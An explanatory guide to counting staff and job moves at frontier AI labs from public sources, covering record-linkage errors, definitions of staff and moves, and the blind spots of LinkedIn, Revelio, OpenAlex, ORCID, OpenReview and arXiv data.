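# Tracking who works at frontier AI labs, and where they move, from public profiles

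## What tracking AI lab staff involves and why it goes wrong

Tracking the staff of frontier AI labs means using public information to find out who works there and where they go when they leave. A frontier lab is a company or unit that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab or DeepSeek. None of these labs publishes a list of its staff, so outsiders have to build a roster of the people who seem to work at a lab on a given date, using job profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, the author lists of research papers, and news reports.

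These sources rarely share an identifier. A job profile usually has no author ID, and a paper gives a name and an institution but no employment history. A person or program therefore has to decide which records describe the same person, a task called record linkage or entity resolution in statistics and computer science. Most errors in the field happen at this step, and a wrong decision produces a career history that no real person had.

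### Who asks, and why

Skilled people are an input to AI, as chips and data are, and anyone who wants to know how strong a company or country is in AI will want to count them. The *AI Talent Report*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) in January 2025, describes the supply of AI talent as an important consideration in judging what the American AI industry can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, goes a little further and calls talent "a quantifiable input", though whether it can be quantified depends a good deal on the record linkage.

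Moves also matter because people take what they know with them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, argue that which companies a firm hires from may matter as much as how many AI workers it hires, because new hires bring unwritten know-how from their last job. The companies seem to agree. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025). Apple is suing OpenAI over an alleged attempt to extract confidential information from job candidates, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

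Researchers who track AI lab staff start with quite different groups of people. Carnegie's team, which took over a project that the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025, starts with people who publish at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and the team studied more than 10,000 of them. Many of those authors are professors and students who have never worked at a frontier lab. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, another think tank, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart started with one company, DeepSeek, and traced the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers.

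Academics and data firms work with much larger datasets. Li and colleagues used about 535 million employment records from the data firm Revelio Labs. Their hiring networks end in 2022, so they miss nearly all the hiring that followed ChatGPT's release. A more recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that follows 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies. Nolan (2026) reported its figures for Fortune in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Investors also have an interest in such data, especially since Li and colleagues found that a firm's position in the hiring network carries some information about its later market value.

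Reporters mostly follow individuals. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer (the design behind most current language models), announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said he was leaving for Anthropic, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported. Tracking moves like these requires no record linkage, because the people moving announced them. Hardly any of the 20,900 people in Zeki's count will ever make the news, so a tracker can follow the rest only through records.

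### Three people with one name

In this invented example, three people share the name Wei Zhang. The first studies language models at a university in Shanghai, the second is an engineer at a frontier lab in San Francisco, and the third is a heart specialist in Chengdu. Each has two public records, and the last column of the table shows information the tracker does not have.

| Record | Where it comes from | Name in the record | Place | Who it really is |
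|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper on language models, 2023 | Wei Zhang | University, Shanghai | The academic |
| 2 | Paper on language models, 2025 | W. Zhang | University, Shanghai | The academic |
| 3 | Job profile, current job since 2024 | Wei Zhang | Frontier lab, San Francisco | The engineer |
| 4 | Author list of a lab's model report, 2025 | Wei Zhang | Frontier lab, San Francisco | The engineer |
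| 5 | Paper on heart disease, 2022 | Wei Zhang | Hospital, Chengdu | The doctor |
| 6 | Hospital staff page, 2024 | Wei Zhang | Hospital, Chengdu | The doctor |

Suppose the tracker joins records 1, 3 and 4 because they have the same name and subject. It also joins 5 and 6, and leaves record 2 on its own because the given name is only an initial.

The tracker has now merged two people named Wei Zhang into one record, which shows a 2023 publication from a Shanghai university and a 2024 start at a San Francisco lab. Li and colleagues count a move whenever two consecutive positions in a career belong to different parent firms. A similar rule that also covers universities would record a move from China to the United States that never happened, since the academic is still in Shanghai. If the engineer at the lab came from a software firm across the bay that the job profile leaves out, that real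 move is also missing from the data.

A false match is a pair of records that were joined but belong to different people, and a missed match is a pair that belong to the same person but were not joined. Kirkendall defines the terms in much the same way in *Weights in Computer Matching Applications and an Information Theoretic Point of View*. Here records 1 and 3 are a false match, as are 1 and 4, while records 1 and 2 are a missed match. In the finished database, the entry that holds records 1, 3 and 4 is a merged profile, because it mixes the records of several people. The academic also has a split profile, because one person's records are spread over two entries.

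Precision is the share of the tracker's links that are correct. Counting every pair inside an entry, the tracker made four links (1–3, 1–4, 3–4 and 5–6), and two are right, so precision is 50 percent. Recall is the share of the true links that the tracker found. It found two of the three (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6), so recall is 67 percent. One wrong decision, to join record 1 to the engineer's job profile, created two false links because it also joined record 1 to everything else in the engineer's entry.

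The headcount is still correct, with three entries for three people, because the merged profile removes one entry and the split profile adds one. Someone who checked only the total would miss both errors.

The missed match also made the false one harder to notice. If record 2 had been merged into the profile too, the career would have run from Shanghai to San Francisco and back within two years, and a careful person might have checked it again. A program that only counts changes of employer would have recorded a second false move, this time a return to China.

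Most people would question a match between the cardiologist and the engineer, because it would show a cardiologist taking up AI engineering. The academic and the engineer work on the same subject, so a false match between them looks plausible and is more likely to end up in a table of talent flows.

Which error does more harm depends on the purpose. Kirkendall separates linking done to gather more facts about one individual, where it matters that the facts all belong to that person, from linking done to build a complete list without duplicates. Following careers is the first kind, and drawing up a roster is closer to the second. A split profile puts the same person on a roster twice, while a false match can remove somebody from it and also invent a move. A tracker that publishes both headcounts and moves from one set of links faces both problems, and a setting that suits the headcounts may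 not suit the moves.

### Why the name is a fair choice

Many people in China share the same full name, which makes researchers hard to tell apart by name alone. Zhang Wei, or Wei Zhang with the family name last, was the most common full name there in 2019, with 252,224 men and 42,058 women using it, according to CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020). International databases add to the ambiguity by printing names in pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, because different characters can share one spelling. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Wang Wei, which can stand for 王伟, 王威 or 王维, among others. Chinese names also lack the middle names and initials that help to tell Western authors apart, and the 100 most common family names cover around 87 percent of the population.

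She and her colleagues measured the loss using 65,241 Chinese physics papers that gave authors' names in characters. The papers contained 81,177 distinct names in characters, but only 68,601 when converted to pinyin, about 15 percent fewer. Even in characters, some authors share a name. Using their method, the team identified roughly 106,000 authors with those 81,177 names.

People cannot always tell whether two papers with the same author name are by the same person. Two native Chinese speakers each judged 80 such pairs from names and titles. They agreed on 70 pairs and disagreed on four, and for the other six one of them could not decide. They resolved all ten by discussion, but no tracker can study pairs one at a time for a whole industry.

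Carnegie's team found that 57 percent of the NeurIPS authors they traced in 2025 had earned their first degree in China, so the names that are hardest to match belong to roughly half of the people in AI a tracker most wants to follow.

Trackers also inherit errors from the databases they build on. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) links computer-science authors on the preprint server arXiv to their profiles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Of 778,676 author entries, about 15 percent are labelled "multi-profile", which seems to mean that OpenAlex had split one author over several profiles. Anyone who treats each profile as one person will count those authors more than once.

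### Where record linkage comes from

Record linkage began with records of births, marriages and deaths. Halbert Dunn, who helped set up the American system of vital statistics, named it in 1946. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, quote his description, in which "Each person in the world creates a Book of Life" and record linkage assembles the pages into a volume. In 1959 Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, added a method that a computer could run. They matched 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 against 114,471 marriages from the preceding ten years, partly to study hereditary disease in families. Their central idea was that rare agreements are better evidence than common ones. Two records that both list a husband from Switzerland and a wife from New Zealand are much more likely to match than two that both list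 a couple born in British Columbia. The computer turned each agreement or disagreement into a number and added the numbers up. By the team's estimate, it found 98.3 percent of the possible links, with 0.7 percent spurious ones mixed in. Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, sorted pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links for a person to review. They proved which rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided once the user has set the tolerable error rates. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, credits Newcombe with the ideas and Fellegi and Sunter with the formal foundations.

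A tracker of AI staff is unlikely to match Newcombe's error rates. Newcombe and colleagues were matching couples, so they had two family names, and nearly 80 percent of the name pairs in their marriage file occurred only once. They also had birthplaces, initials and often ages. In a test on 2,174 links, removing the ages raised spurious links from 0.23 percent to 1.2 percent. A job profile and a conference paper may share only one name and a rough line of work.

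Newcombe and colleagues also warned that spurious links would grow in proportion to the size of the file. As a hypothetical example, comparing Zeki's 20,900 people with the 25,677 NeurIPS authors would involve about 537 million pairs. A matcher that wrongly joined only one pair in a million would produce about 537 false matches. If 2,000 of Zeki's people really had a paper at the conference, and the matcher found every one of them, its precision would be 79 percent, meaning that about one link in five would be false.

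### The order of the work

The order of the steps matters because later steps cannot fix earlier mistakes. The first step is deciding who counts as lab staff and what counts as a move. Zeki, for instance, leaves out managers, executives and interns, so a researcher who becomes a manager might drop out of its count without leaving the lab. The next step is choosing sources. Nolan points out that Zeki's figures may be too low because it relies on public information. Matching cannot recover someone with no public record.

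The next step is to match the records, either with probabilistic methods that follow Newcombe, Fellegi and Sunter or with trained models, which now include language models. The matches are then scored against a gold standard, a set of links that people have checked by reliable means, to measure how often they are wrong. This gives the error rate for links, which differs from the error rate for moves, so a further calculation is needed to get from one to the other.

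A reader can use those tools to examine a published study closely. The work on DeepSeek's authors is a good first case because its starting list is public. Other trackers and their claims about the labs can come next. Those assessments should come before asking which kinds of AI oversight could rely on such numbers, and what privacy law and fairness require towards the people in the files.

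## Deciding who counts as lab staff and what counts as a move

Two trackers could match the same records correctly and still publish different numbers because they define "staff" and "move" differently. It is best to write the definitions down before collecting data, since researchers may later be tempted to pick whichever ones give the more interesting result.

### Who is on the staff

The population is the set of people a tracker wants to count, whether or not it can find them all. Zeki Data's is fairly narrow. As Nolan describes it, Zeki counts research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that several labs give to both researchers and engineers. It leaves out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff. Where researchers and engineers share a title, a tracker who wants to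 count only researchers will need other evidence, such as papers.

Data annotators can change the total more than any other group. They label and write the examples that a model learns from, often on temporary contracts. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, they were the biggest team, with about 1,500 people, until the company laid off at least 500 of them in September 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Suppose a lab has 1,500 annotators and 400 researchers and engineers, and in one year 500 annotators and 20 researchers leave. The lab has lost 27 percent of its staff but only 5 percent of its researchers and engineers, and only the second figure has much to do with research talent.

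Interns affect counts of moves more than headcounts. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a lab and then goes back to university appears to have changed employer twice. A hundred such interns a year would add 200 moves, half of which would look like people leaving the lab for academia. Visiting professors cause a similar problem, except that they usually keep their university job throughout. A tracker can avoid most of these problems by counting interns and visiting professors separately from staff.

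### Google or Google DeepMind

Anyone tracking moves also has to decide whether to count the lab or its parent firm as the employer. Li and colleagues compare parent firms, so under their rule a switch from Google DeepMind to another part of Google is not a move. Someone studying frontier labs will usually want to count the lab itself as the employer, because most of Google's staff do not train AI models.

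The lab's boundary keeps shifting. Google merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization* reported that it later moved the team behind the Gemini app into the lab. In August 2026, staff heard at a meeting that some teams were moving out of the lab into corporate Google, according to Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. If 50 people transfer this way, a tracker that counts moves out of the lab records 50 departures, while one that counts moves out of the parent company records none.

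Growth figures have the same weakness. Zeki estimated that Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount grew about 27 percent a year. Nolan does not explain how Zeki treated the Brain merger. If the early figures leave Brain out, some of that growth came from the merger.

Acquisitions can create even more false moves. SpaceX has bought xAI, so a program that compares employer names could record xAI's entire staff as moving to SpaceX. To prevent this, a tracker can keep a dated list of which unit belonged to which parent, and count a move only when the person changes jobs. It can then publish separate figures for the lab and its parent.

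### Paper authors or job profiles

A roster can start from the author and contributor lists in a lab's model reports, or from every job profile that names the lab. A contributor list comes from the lab itself, and some labs, including DeepSeek, sort contributors by the kind of work they did. But it can include outside collaborators and people who left before publication, and it omits staff who worked on something else. Profiles cover more kinds of staff, but they depend on what people choose to write about themselves.

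The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, names 29 authors. According to Zeki, 13 of them, or 45 percent, have since left DeepMind. Because a paper's author list is fixed, it is clear which group the percentage describes, but the figure doesn't cover anyone DeepMind hired later.

Even this small count depends on the definition of employer. Nolan notes that DeepMind has reassigned most of the paper's authors, and some staff went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind that still belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent. A scientist who went there left DeepMind but not Alphabet. If any of the 13 made that move, Alphabet lost fewer people than DeepMind did.

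### Moves and movers

A move is one person's change of employer between two dates, under a stated definition. A mover is a person who makes at least one move. The number of moves exceeds the number of movers whenever someone moves more than once, which happens often in this field.

Barret Zoph spent six years as a research scientist at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2022, where he became a vice president of research. He left in late 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that he returned to OpenAI with two colleagues in January 2026. He left again in June, after five months (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August he said he would join Google DeepMind, according to the Reuters article *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret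 Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026).

He moved twice between OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which counts as two moves but one mover. Over his whole career he made four moves, and OpenAI gained him twice and lost him twice, for a net change of zero. These counts are easy to get wrong when summarising a table. Keenable's *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025*, a list that software compiled from web pages, gives 19 moves by 15 people, although its rows name 18 people.

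Infrequent checks can also miss moves and record false ones. For example, a tracker that compared rosters every 1 September would find Zoph at OpenAI in 2024, at Thinking Machines in 2025 and, if he had started by then, at Google DeepMind in 2026. It would miss his return to OpenAI and record a direct move from Thinking Machines to Google DeepMind that never happened.

Noam Shazeer's career is another complicated case. He left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, according to RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal to license Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). In June 2026 he announced that he was moving to OpenAI.

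In 2024, Google made a deal with Character.AI that Axios describes as a way to hire Shazeer and part of his team. The deal had much the same effect as a small acquisition, but Google did not buy the company, so a rule that ignores people who change employer through an acquisition would not cover it. It seems right to count these hires as moves, since the people did change employer, but to label them as part of a deal, because 30 people arriving through one deal are weaker evidence of a lab's appeal than 30 people who each chose to apply.

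The table applies four rules to both careers, starting from each man's first period at Google and treating Google as one employer.

| What the tracker counts | Zoph | Shazeer |
|---|---|---|
| Every change of employer | 4 | 3 |
| Only direct moves between Google and OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Only moves to a company that is new to the person | 2 | 2 |
| Movers | 1 | 1 |

The third row depends on treating Google as one employer. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* describes Google DeepMind as "not quite the one he left", and a tracker that treats Google Brain as a separate employer would record three new companies for Zoph. The count also depends on which staff are included. Zeki's rule leaves out executives, so on a strict reading it would drop Zoph's last three moves: to Thinking Machines as chief technology officer, back to OpenAI as head of enterprise sales, and to Google DeepMind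 as a vice president.

### Gaps, founders and second jobs

The second row of the table leaves out Thinking Machines, which arguably was not yet a frontier lab, since by January 2026 it had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models. But without Thinking Machines, a tracker would show Zoph's year or so there as a gap in his time at OpenAI, just as it would show a sabbatical. A sabbatical that ends at the same employer should not count as a move, so a tracker also needs to record jobs outside the labs to tell the two apart.

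Most trackers will also need to limit how long a gap between jobs can be for the change to count as a move. Zoph's latest gap lasted about two months. A three-month limit would record researchers held back by Google DeepMind's longer noncompete clauses as leaving the field. A one-year limit would count most of them as moving, but figures for the latest year would stay provisional because some people who left recently won't have started their next job.

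Tables of moves between labs often leave out founders. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). They clearly left Google, but a new startup is unlikely to be on a list of frontier labs. By Zeki's figures, 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A table that covered only moves to those three companies would miss the other 40 percent.

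Some people hold two jobs at once. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined OpenAI in June 2026, said he would stay on as a nonresident fellow at a think tank. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced Demis Hassabis as both chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he also runs Isomorphic Labs. Li and colleagues' rule relies on consecutive positions, so it works less well when positions overlap. A program that sorted Hassabis's jobs by starting date might report that he had left DeepMind for Alphabet. One solution is to choose a main employer for each person and count a move only when that employer changes. But public profiles rarely give working hours, so the choice will often depend on job titles.

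### Which date to record

A move can have at least five dates: the announcement, the last day in the old job, the first day in the new one, the day the person edits a profile, and the first paper that names the new employer. These dates can be months apart. OpenAI announced Zoph's return on 14 January 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

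The year of his earlier move depends on which date is used. Zoph left OpenAI in late 2024, as Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* also reports, but Keenable dates his move to February 2025. He spent about 11 months at the startup if he started in February, and at most 16 if he started when he left OpenAI. The Next Web gives roughly 18 months, which fits neither date.

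Departures can be just as hard to date. When xAI laid off its annotators, it cut off their access to company systems at once but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or 30 November, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. Trackers could date the same layoffs to the third or fourth quarter of 2025, depending on whether they use the loss of access or the end of pay.

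Job titles are a poor guide to when people joined a company. The researcher David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence early in 2026, and the company added six "cofounders" in September (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Assuming that cofounders joined at the start would date those six moves months too early.

The first day in the new job is probably the best date to use, because that is when the person changed employer. When only another date is available, the tracker can record which kind it is. Papers are the slowest evidence, and someone who stays for five months, as Zoph did on his return to OpenAI, may never publish one from that job. Mixing kinds of date also causes errors. For example, if a tracker dates famous researchers' moves by announcements and everyone else's by profile edits, the famous researchers will seem to leave first even when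 the whole team left together.

### Why a count of departures is not enough

A large lab can lose more people than a small one and still keep a larger share of its staff. To compare them, a tracker needs a departure rate, which is the number of departures in a period divided by a headcount. The table below shows how growth affects this rate. The two labs, their sizes and their departures are invented, but the growth rates are the ones Zeki gave for Google DeepMind (27 percent) and Anthropic (152 percent).

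| | Larger lab | Smaller lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 5,000 | 400 |
| Staff at the end of the year | 6,350 | 1,008 |
| Departures during the year | 300 | 60 |
| Departures as a share of starting staff | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Departures as a share of average staff | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The larger lab loses five times as many people, but the smaller one loses a larger share of its staff. The smaller lab's departure rate is 2.5 times the larger lab's as a share of starting staff, but only 1.6 times as a share of average staff. Average staff is the fairer denominator for a lab growing this fast, because many of the people who could have left were not there in January.

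Founding teams are an extreme case. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026, nine of the 11 people who had co-founded xAI with Musk had left. Those nine departures are 82 percent of a small group, and applying that rate to the rest of xAI's staff would be a mistake.

Zeki also reports the ratio of arrivals to departures, which fell at Google DeepMind from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. This ratio can fall just because hiring slows, so it does not measure how likely staff are to leave. A lab that hires 240 people and loses 20 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it then hires only 40 and still loses 20, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. The figure of 400 or more former Apple employees at OpenAI is a stock, meaning the number there at one time. Some may have left Apple years ago and worked elsewhere in between, so converting the figure into a yearly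 flow or a rate would require their job dates and Apple's headcount.

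## Public sources and what each one misses

Applying any of these definitions requires names, employers and job dates, which have to come from records that people made for other purposes, such as finding a job or getting credit for a paper. Each kind of record leaves out particular groups of staff, and anyone who doesn't know which groups are missing may mistake a gap in the data for a change at a lab.

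### Professional profiles

LinkedIn is the usual starting point for job histories. Members write their own profiles, which normally give employers, job titles, dates and education. They must use their real or preferred professional names, according to LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026), so a researcher may use one name there and another on papers. Nobody has to join, and members can leave out any job.

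Late profile updates probably cause more errors than lies do. A lab with about 1,000 staff might lose 100 people a year and hire 300. If the people who leave take six months on average to update their profiles, about 50 of them will seem to work there at any time. If new hires take three months, about 75 current staff will be missing. A roster built from these profiles would be only 25 people short, but it would contain 125 errors. Someone who leaves and never updates LinkedIn stays on the roster permanently.

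Members also choose how to describe their work. An agency contractor working at a lab may list the lab as their employer, and an engineer who mostly maintains databases can use the title "AI engineer". A tracker that searches for AI job titles will count both.

Most of the fake accounts that LinkedIn counts never became visible profiles. The site blocked or removed more than 121 million in 2023, according to Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*. Members encountered about 428,000 of these, or 0.35 percent. The share was similar in the first half of 2019, when LinkedIn stopped 21.6 million fake accounts, 95 percent of them at registration, and removed 67,000 after members flagged them, according to The Hill's *LinkedIn says it blocked or removed more than 21M fake accounts* (2019). Neither total includes the fakes that LinkedIn failed to find, which are the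 ones a tracker would collect.

Many fake accounts don't last long. LinkedIn alleged in a lawsuit that two software companies had used millions of them to copy profiles, and that it usually blocked the accounts within hours (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). A fake lab employee created for fraud or spying would have to last longer to be useful. LinkedIn also has investigators who look for accounts run by governments, but it gives no estimate of how many remain.

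Verification helps a little. LinkedIn had verified 115 million members by September 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями*. The site has more than a billion members, so most are unverified. It also now lets members confirm that they worked or studied with someone, if they are verified themselves and have been connected to that person for at least a year. The one-year requirement makes this less useful for tracking recent moves, because new colleagues may have been connected for only a few weeks.

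LinkedIn's coverage of China is thin. The company closed its Chinese social network in 2021 and closed the replacement, a jobs app, in 2023. Many professionals in China use domestic services such as Maimai. This probably distorts the recorded direction of moves as well as the totals. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco has a reason to create a profile and fill in earlier jobs, but one who moves back has little reason to update it and may still appear to be in San Francisco years later.

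### What researchers get from Revelio

Researchers who need millions of career histories usually buy them from a data firm such as Revelio Labs, which turns online profiles into a table of jobs. Each row lists a title, an employer, start and end dates and sometimes a description. Any error in the original profile carries over, and the firm can introduce more when it matches employer names to companies.

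Li and colleagues used a dataset covering 58 countries but kept only publicly listed firms headquartered in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia, and only moves within one of those regions. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so the network does not include researchers' moves from Google to either one.

Revelio's records run to 2024, but the study covers only 2010 to 2022 because the coverage of moves gets worse after that. This may be partly because people update their profiles late. If so, any tracker that uses profiles will tend to show a recent drop in moves, even when people are changing jobs as often as before.

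The study's method of identifying AI jobs could also miss lab staff. Li and colleagues searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, and classed a job as non-AI if it matched none of them or had no usable text. The title "member of technical staff" contains no obvious AI term, so a lab researcher with that title and an empty description would probably count as a non-AI worker. The study also classifies each move by the job the person is leaving, so a physicist who leaves a non-AI job to train language models is not part of the AI network.

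In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million Revelio job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers' moves among over 16,000 US companies. They found that companies became more productive as a result of AI investments by the firms they hired from. These gains were two to three times those from traditional IT, after adjusting for workforce size, and came mainly from hiring from firms that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly.

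Profile data suits that kind of question better than it suits a count of moves between two labs. Random errors in individual careers tend to weaken an average over thousands of companies, but they rarely reverse it. But if the true number of moves between two labs is 20, ten false ones would inflate the count by half. The two studies also use the same data supplier, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the profiles are accurate.

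### How OpenAlex assigns papers to people

Papers give a different view of a career, because the author's name and institution appear on a dated document. OpenAlex collects these details and groups papers into more than 100 million author profiles. Its help pages, OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* and OpenAlex's *Authors Overview*, describe the process, which works roughly like this:

1. OpenAlex receives the details of a paper from sources such as Crossref, which registers publications, and PubMed, a medical database. Each name on the paper becomes an authorship, meaning one person's place on one paper.
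2. A program matches the printed affiliation to an institution in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research bodies.
3. The program shortens the name to a rough key, such as "j priem" for Jason Priem, and gathers other authorships with that key as possible matches. Limiting comparisons in this way is called blocking. Wei Zhang would presumably share a key with Wen Zhang and every other W. Zhang.
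4. A machine-learning model compares the candidates on their names, co-authors, institutions, research topics and citations, and on their ORCID iDs if they have them. An ORCID iD is a 16-digit number that a researcher can register and attach to papers.
5. OpenAlex adds the authorship to a profile and works out the profile's details again from all the papers in it.

OpenAlex keeps no separate career history, so a person's "last known institution" is the one on their most recent paper. In an invented example, if OpenAlex added a 2025 paper by an academic named Wei Zhang to the profile of an engineer with the same name, the engineer's apparent employer could change from a San Francisco lab to a Shanghai university. A tracker that checked the field every month would record that as a move.

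OpenAlex can also credit a paper to the wrong institution, particularly when companies or small institutes have short names or few papers. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* gives the example of a company, Optical Sciences, that was credited with papers from a University of Arizona centre with a similar name. OpenAlex checked about 2.5 million affiliation texts linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists, and removed 6,191 false links. That is only about a quarter of one percent, but the matching is least reliable for organisations like young AI labs with short names and few papers.

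OpenAlex's author IDs have also changed. In July 2023 it introduced a better matching model and gave every author a new ID, so a tracker with older data can't follow people across that date by ID alone. After OpenAlex rebuilt its software in 2025, Iremonger (2025) reported in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors* that only 30 percent of the author IDs on papers appeared in the author table, down from 98.9 percent. A tracker should therefore keep a dated copy of the data behind each published figure, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell later whether people changed jobs or their IDs changed.

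### ORCID and the unfinished repair

A shared ORCID iD is the best evidence OpenAlex has that two papers belong to one person, but many papers don't carry one. About one authorship in 13 has an iD on papers from 2010 to 2019, according to OpenAlex's *ORCID*, and about four in ten do from 2023 onward. OpenAlex doesn't look people up in the ORCID registry when it matches a new paper, so an iD helps only if it comes with the paper.

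The registry itself is also a source, since researchers can list their jobs and employment dates there. Its October 2025 public file contained about 25 million profiles, according to Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs. But researchers decide what to enter, and an engineer at a lab that rarely publishes has little reason to register.

In 2024 OpenAlex added much more ORCID data, which linked 56 million more authorships to an ORCID iD. Priem (2024) explained in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* that this also introduced two kinds of error. Some ORCID records contained typos or listed papers by other people. ORCID records also don't show which name on a paper belongs to the researcher, so OpenAlex had to match the names itself and sometimes chose the wrong co-author. One such mistake could cause others, because giving an authorship to one person takes it away from another.

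Wrong ORCID iDs can also merge the records of people who share a name. Summers's *ORCID assignment* describes a paper by a University of Haifa researcher that appeared in OpenAlex with the iD of a Stanford researcher of the same name. Different iDs don't reliably keep people's records separate either, because OpenAlex allows for researchers who have registered more than once. It may merge two authorships with different iDs if the names, institutions and co-authors are similar enough.

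Priem expected a fix in January 2025. A year later OpenAlex (2026) promised a complete rewrite of its author matching by the end of March 2026, but it missed that deadline, as its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) acknowledged. By then the team had used conflicting IDs to split about 3.2 million merged profiles and had written a new program for reading names, but it had yet to rejoin most of the split profiles. It also estimated that ORCID data was right about 95 percent of the time, and said that earlier versions of its system had spread the errors by treating all the data as correct.

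Users still found serious errors that May. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) described a paper on metal alloys whose author's profile carried a protein researcher's ORCID iD. Augustyn's team had found several such cases in a brief check and no longer trusted the data. In September OpenAlex merged smaller profiles into larger ones with the same iD, and used public ORCID records to move papers to their authors' main profiles. These were one-off repairs, and OpenAlex does not regularly recheck older papers. The profiles are better than in 2024, but a tracker still has to check them before counting moves.

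The computer-science bibliography dblp sometimes leaves papers unassigned when several people share a name. Its *Yuxin Song* page, for example, lists papers whose author dblp has not yet identified. This leaves some papers out of a researcher's record but avoids combining different people's work into one career. OpenAIRE, a European research database, added its own researcher profiles in 2026. It takes some affiliations from OpenAlex, so a match between the two may be a shared error.

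### OpenReview and arXiv

OpenReview, the website that manages peer review for many machine-learning conferences, has some of the most useful records. Conferences such as NeurIPS require authors to have a profile there, and use it to avoid sending papers to reviewers with a conflict of interest. A profile can include jobs and degrees with their years, and links to the person's LinkedIn, ORCID, dblp and Google Scholar pages. Those links can connect a job history to a list of papers without guesswork based on names.

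The site also gives people with the same name different IDs by adding a number to the end, so two people called Wei Zhang would have IDs ending in 1 and 2. However, one person who opens two accounts also gets two IDs. Researchers write their own histories and may not update them until their next submission, so someone who joins a lab and stops submitting papers can have a university listed as their current employer for years. Infrastructure engineers who never submit papers may not appear at all.

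Preprints on arXiv usually appear within days of submission, much sooner than journal articles, but the site's records often give no affiliation. COMET (2026) trained a small language model to extract affiliations from the papers, and released open data for everything on arXiv as of December 2025. With that data, a tracker can search for a lab's papers without reading every title page. Because a model extracted the affiliations, some may be wrong, and a paper may name the institution where the author did the work, even if the author has since left.

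### When labs publish less

All of these scholarly sources become less useful as labs publish less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety, and other labs have also become more careful about what they release. A researcher may do important work for several years without appearing on a paper.

How often a researcher publishes can greatly affect how long a job move takes to show up in papers. If a researcher's papers come out at random, at an average of two a year, the first paper from a new job takes six months on average, and the chance of a year without any papers is about 14 percent. At an average of one paper every two years, the average wait rises to two years, and the chance of a year without any papers rises to about 61 percent.

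Lower output also makes papers show moves that never happened. A researcher might publish from a university in 2021, work at one lab from 2022 to 2024 without publishing, and then publish from a second lab in 2025. The papers would show a direct move from the university to the second lab and omit the first lab's hire and loss. A secretive lab can therefore appear to have few people joining or leaving. If fewer of a lab's researchers appear on papers, the lab may only have tightened its publication rules.

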